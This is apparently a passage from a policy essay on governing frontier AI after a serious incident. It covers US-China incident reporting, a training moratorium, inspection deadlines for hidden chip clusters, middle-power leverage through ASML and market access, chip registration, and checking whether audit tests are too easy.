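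The two governments would first need to establish what had happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on when to notify each other. He also says the channel would need dedicated technical staff. Without them, either government might mistake an accident in the other country for a deliberate attack.

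A moratorium should come first because each government could impose it without waiting for a treaty. The US government would be in a stronger position if Congress had already given it the power to stop training runs at every company. Barnett and colleagues outline a plan for governments that decide late, in which they respond to the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. If governments had to switch off whole data centres, pressure to end the moratorium would grow quickly.

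The breakout calculation gives a rough deadline for the treaty. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 289 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so mutual inspections would have to begin well within that time. A treaty drafted after the incident would probably come too late. If the United States and China had spent six months exchanging accusations without opening any sites to inspection, each would have good reason to assume the other was preparing to resume.

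If only middle powers are willing to act, a moratorium on their own training would achieve little, because American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models. A treaty that simply banned dangerous AI would have a similar problem. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state as a party, and has not led to the dismantling of any warheads.

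The companies want access to the coalition's markets, which would give the coalition leverage. The Netherlands could also threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so Washington could retaliate directly. The coalition would therefore be wise to start with tests and audits and keep equipment controls in reserve. Its members would also need alternative AI services, or they might give in as soon as a major company withdrew.

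Middle powers could meanwhile require registration of the chips on their territory, including those in foreign-owned data centres. They do not need American or Chinese permission. Registration would not slow the leading developers, but it would make hidden clusters harder to build in third countries and give inspectors a head start if the United States and China later agreed to a halt.

The coalition would have failed if companies kept full access to its markets without opening their training records to auditors. A less obvious warning sign would be every model passing the coalition's tests. The rules might have made companies more careful, or the tests might be too easy. To find out which, evaluators would have to run the tests on models known to have dangerous abilities.
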